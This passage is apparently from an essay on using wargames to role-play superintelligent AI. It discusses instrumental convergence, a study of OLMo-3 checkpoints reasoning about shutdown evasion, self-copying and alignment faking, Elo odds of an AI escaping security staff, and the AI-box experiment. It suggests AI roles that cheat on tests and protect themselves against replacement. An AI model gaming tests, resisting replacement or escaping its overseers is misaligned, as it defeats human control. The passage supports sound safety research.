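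Bostrom also warns against giving AI human motives, using an example from Yudkowsky. The covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists seem to have assumed that a giant insect would be attracted to her because a man would be. People playing an AI can make the same mistake less obviously by giving their character pride, resentment towards its makers or pleasure in outwitting them.

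A player can also make the AI too consistent. Someone given one goal on a card and four hours to pursue it will probably direct every action towards it. Wargaming practice encourages this. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006), Robert Rubel, then head of wargaming at the US Naval War College, writes that wargames depend on players making the best decisions they can, and that careless or capricious play can invalidate the results. This rule suits someone playing an enemy admiral, but it doesn't allow for an AI whose aims conflict or change from one situation to the next.

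Omohundro expects an AI that can improve itself to look for inconsistencies in its preferences and remove them before competitors exploit them, until it behaves like the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, for example, would travel in circles, wasting time and money.

Bostrom is more doubtful, because an agent that does not expect to meet anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies may have little reason to spend effort removing them. Omohundro's argument also applies mainly to an AI that can examine and rewrite itself, so it is a better guide to the final rounds of an exercise, when the AI may be superhuman, than to the earlier ones.

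### What real models have done

The behaviour of real models partly supports both views. In the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, Claude models pursued a narrow task much as Omohundro expected his chess robot to, but they apparently had no goal beyond it. A player who portrayed these models as secretly wanting to survive would have given the attacks a plausible but incorrect motive.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, studied how training changes such behaviour. They tested 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, from different points late in its training. Each version attempted the same 76 tasks, which covered evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. Another language model judged whether each answer contained the relevant kind of reasoning.

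The earliest version produced such reasoning in 25% of tasks. The proportion rose to 46% fairly early in reinforcement learning, the stage when a model earns rewards for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then fell to 12% in the finished model. A larger version of OLMo-3 started at 36% and ended at 22%. These results are evidence against the simple idea that the more developers train a model to pursue an objective, the more it will seek power.

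The peak is less certain than the overall decline. A second judge agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average, but on only 55% at the peak. Thirteen tasks produced such reasoning in the earliest version but not in the finished model, and three did the reverse. But Alparslan and colleagues cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. This kind of training often makes models' reasoning longer, so some answers from later versions may have been cut off before a plan appeared. Alparslan and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiment measured what the models wrote rather than their goals.

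The instrumental-convergence argument is therefore a reasonable guide for playing a highly capable AI with long-term goals and few rivals. For an AI closer to current models, players need to allow for narrower, less stable goals. An organiser could give the AI player several cards, each applying in a different situation. For instance, the AI might do honest work on most tasks, cheat when a test is easy to game, and protect itself only when someone mentions replacing it. Other players might find this character unconvincing because they would be looking for a single plan that explained everything.

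### Ideas that would never occur to the player

Even a player with exactly the right goals would have only human ideas about how to achieve them. Thomas Schelling described the general problem in a 1987 essay quoted in the blog post *Thomas Schelling* (2020). He wrote that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

Schelling meant this as an argument for games, because an opponent might think of things a planner would miss. But the person playing the AI cannot list the ideas that would never occur to him either. A game draws on the ideas of everyone in the room, and a superintelligence might have ideas that none of them would have.

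Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, encountered the problem in the 1960s, when he wanted to write about a person with greatly increased intelligence. By his account, the editor John W. Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. In a 1993 essay, Vinge argued that writers who tried to predict the future realistically faced an opaque wall at the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence.

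Yudkowsky has explained the same idea using chess. You can't predict every move of a much stronger player, because if you could, you would play just as well yourself. But you can confidently predict that he will beat you. Similarly, people may be able to foresee that a superintelligence would defeat them without knowing how it would win.

### What an umpire can do with a win rate

The Elo chess rating system quantifies this kind of prediction. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), with a draw counting as half a win. The expected score is 0.5 when the ratings are equal, about 0.91 with a 400-point lead, and about 0.99 with an 800-point lead.

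An umpire could give the AI a higher Elo rating than the humans and roll dice to settle each contest between them. If the AI had to win five contests in a row to escape, with no draws, it would escape about 62% of the time with a 400-point lead (0.909^5) and about 95% of the time with an 800-point lead. The umpire's choice of rating would therefore strongly affect whether the AI escaped. Chess ratings are based on games against other rated players, but there is no record of contests between a superintelligence and a company's security staff on which to base the AI's rating.

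The formula also doesn't supply any moves, so players can learn from the win rate that they should expect to lose, but not what to do about it. Suppose the security team has disconnected a data centre, changed every password and posted guards. The umpire rolls the dice and announces that the AI has escaped, and the players ask how. If the umpire says the AI bribed a guard, they can object that they had thought of that. If the umpire says no human could understand the method, they have no weakness to fix.

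An umpire who gives the AI the same chance of success whatever the humans have done also makes precautions seem useless, even though they may be among the few advantages people have. A chess grandmaster who starts without a queen may lose to a much weaker player, and limits on an AI's computing power or internet access are meant to handicap it in a similar way.

### Substitutes for superior ability

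Organisers can make an ordinary person a stronger AI player in several ways. The simplest is to give the player more time, by pausing the game or providing the scenario weeks in advance. Extra time prevents careless mistakes and helps a player who can recognise a good plan but needs to search for it. It helps much less if the player lacks a crucial idea. A chess beginner with a week for each move would make fewer blunders but would still not play like a grandmaster.

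A team playing the AI has a wider range of ideas than one player, especially if its members are experts in different subjects. But adding people does not guarantee better judgement. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played an internet game against tens of thousands of people, who discussed and voted on their moves. They gave him a difficult game but still lost. A team also has to settle its disagreements, which may make its AI more cautious or more prone to compromise than a single mind would be.

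Organisers can also show the AI player information that the other players think is secret. A mediocre poker player who can see everyone's cards will usually beat an expert, using real moves that the others can study afterwards. In an AI exercise, the player might read the government's private messages, which would represent an AI that had hacked them or could predict what officials would decide. This method works well for portraying an AI that knows more than people do, but it does not help the player imagine a new technology.

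Dice bonuses are popular because they can represent any kind of superiority and take almost no time to apply. But like the Elo formula, they make the AI more successful without improving its plans.

A language model could help the player by proposing plans, writing persuasive messages or looking for mistakes in the defenders' arrangements. It may be better at some technical subjects than anyone present. The umpire may then have to judge plans beyond his expertise, and might reject a good one or accept one that only sounds impressive. Safety training and the caution that Zhang and colleagues observed could also make a model less helpful to someone playing a dangerous AI.

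Another option is to stop the game once the AI becomes more capable than anyone can portray. The players would not find out who won, but they could still examine every decision that led to that point. In the Washington session, for example, play could have stopped as soon as the players unplugged the servers.

Hidden information and an early stop are the easiest of these to defend, because neither requires anyone to pretend to know what a superintelligence would think of. Time, teams and language models also lead to plans that people can examine. Dice bonuses help keep a game moving, but any success that depends on them comes from the organisers' assumptions.

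### When an ordinary person wins as the AI

Supporters of these games have a good reply to the objection that nobody can play a superintelligence. If an ordinary person wins as the AI, a more capable mind in the same position could have won by making the same moves. The person's performance is a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. Yudkowsky's case for the AI-box experiment relied on this reasoning.

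The argument holds only if the rules deny the AI player powers that a real AI would lack and let the defenders do what real defenders could do. The AI-box experiment meets the first condition fairly well for persuasion, because the AI player had to come up with the actual arguments. It meets the second less well, because the gatekeeper could not consult anyone or refer the decision to a committee. Yudkowsky's three wins therefore suggest that one isolated person is a poor safeguard, but not that a well-run company would release the AI.

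The defenders must also be competent and want to win. A victory over friends who were tired, or who thought a disaster would make a better story, is weak evidence of how the AI would fare against trained staff with their jobs at stake. The umpire has to be fair as well, and can't simply rule that the AI's arguments succeed. Each dice bonus or other aid that an organiser adds to make the AI seem superhuman also weakens the lower bound set by its victory.

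A player's win is evidence of what a real AI could do only if the AI would be at least as good as the player at whatever won the game. An AI could be much better than people at mathematics but worse at noticing that an old friend is bored. If the player won by exploiting that boredom, the AI might not be able to do the same. Even a fair win doesn't show whether an AI would try to do what the player did, since that depends on its goals.

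A loss by the AI player is much harder to interpret, because a better player might have won. Suppose an ordinary person playing the AI would win one game in 20. That person would have about a 21% chance of losing 30 games in a row (0.95^30). But according to the Elo formula, a player 800 points stronger would win about 84% of games against the same defenders. A long run of wins could therefore give the defenders false confidence.

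Losses can still provide some evidence. The Elo calculation assumes that skill continues to matter, which may not be true if the defenders can cut off the power and the AI has no way to prevent it. If many skilled players in the AI role, with plenty of time and full knowledge of the defences, all failed for the same reason, that reason would be worth investigating, and engineers could test the defence directly instead of relying on the game.

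### Whether games only return their designers' beliefs

The designers of any wargame write the scenario, choose the roles and often umpire the play, so the result may simply reflect what they already believed. In the 1950s, RAND's mathematicians and social scientists each developed games about the Cold War. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reports that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons while the social scientists showed restraint, and attributes the difference mainly to the greater realism of the social scientists' game, which engaged the players' emotions. Someone who had seen only one of the games could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how leaders would behave.

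Games do not always turn out as their designers expect. In an interview with WGBH, a participant in early American crisis games recalled thinking it would be easy to create situations that escalated to the brink of nuclear war. The first game he joined was meant to study the headquarters of the US nuclear bomber force, because the organisers believed the important events would happen there, but after many games nothing much had happened there.

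War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a series of American games about Vietnam in the 1960s that produced remarkably consistent findings, even though the players, situations and rules varied. In 1962, players on the communist side said they had aimed to win even if it took years, while the American side seemed to be trying not to lose. The lesson was that American troops sent into such a war would be there for some time.

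These examples are encouraging, though people are more likely to remember games that proved right. The designers of the Vietnam games could also draw on real knowledge of both sides. AI exercises can surprise their organisers too, as when AI players refused to build their successors, but a surprise shows only that the organisers did not determine everything that happened.

The dispute dates back to at least 1964, when Schelling, Robert Levine and William Jones debated the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games in papers that circulated within RAND. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) notes that Levine republished the whole exchange in 1991 because he felt the issues were still relevant.

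### Finding problems and preparing people

Many wargaming theorists accept much of the objection but deny that games are meant to forecast. The policy researcher Edward Parson, whose work Avin and colleagues summarise, considers role-play suitable when the outcome depends on decisions by several parties, when their options are unclear, and when many complex organisations may have to work together. A crisis involving advanced AI could easily meet all three conditions. But a game can suit a problem by Parson's conditions without its ending being likely.

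Rubel argues that a wargame can never be truly predictive and is at best "indicative", meaning that it can reveal possibilities and show how one event might lead to another. He also warns that games can produce "valid-looking garbage" through errors he calls game artifacts. For example, an umpire might look up a weapon's effects in the wrong table, and the players would then make sensible decisions based on a false result. People may never notice a wrong guess about what a superintelligence could do because, unlike with the weapon, they have no table to check it against.

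Other findings do not depend on the simulation being accurate. Rubel describes a homeland security game in which a state agency learned that it had to formally request federal help in a disaster. That legal requirement would have applied whatever disaster the designers had chosen. He also notes that officers who pass orders to one another through their normal procedures during a game are really communicating, even though the battle is simulated. Likewise, if officials in an AI exercise discover that nobody knows who has the authority to shut down a data centre, they can fix the problem even if the game's AI was implausible.

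*Why Wargaming Works* (Perla and McGrady, 2011) argues that players gain a kind of artificial experience by making decisions, living with the consequences and feeling some of the pressure. This can help them cope with a real crisis that differs in its details from the one they practised. The paper credits the US Navy's games in the 1920s and 1930s with helping to train the commanders who won the war in the Pacific, even though those games had not prepared Nimitz for kamikaze attacks. But it describes wargaming's record as uneven. A game that the US emergency agency FEMA played in July 2004 did not seem to help it respond effectively to Hurricane Katrina.

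Perla and McGrady also recognise that experience in a game can influence people "for good or ill". As an example of the power of stories, they describe how a novel about biological terrorism alarmed President Bill Clinton in 1998, at about the same time as the White House held a wargame on the subject. Clinton then asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. However, a novel or a game can have such an effect without being accurate.

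According to Washingtonian, Perla and McGrady believe that a successful game should seem real and confront players with an adversary they would probably never have imagined. An AI with strange goals can be such an adversary, but players may remember a vivid AI villain after they have forgotten that someone made it up. Officials who have practised only against an AI that bargains and threatens may be slow to recognise one that is recklessly pursuing its task. Organisers can reduce this risk by running the same crisis with several different kinds of AI, and by telling players afterwards which of the AI's actions came from the person playing it, the dice or the script.
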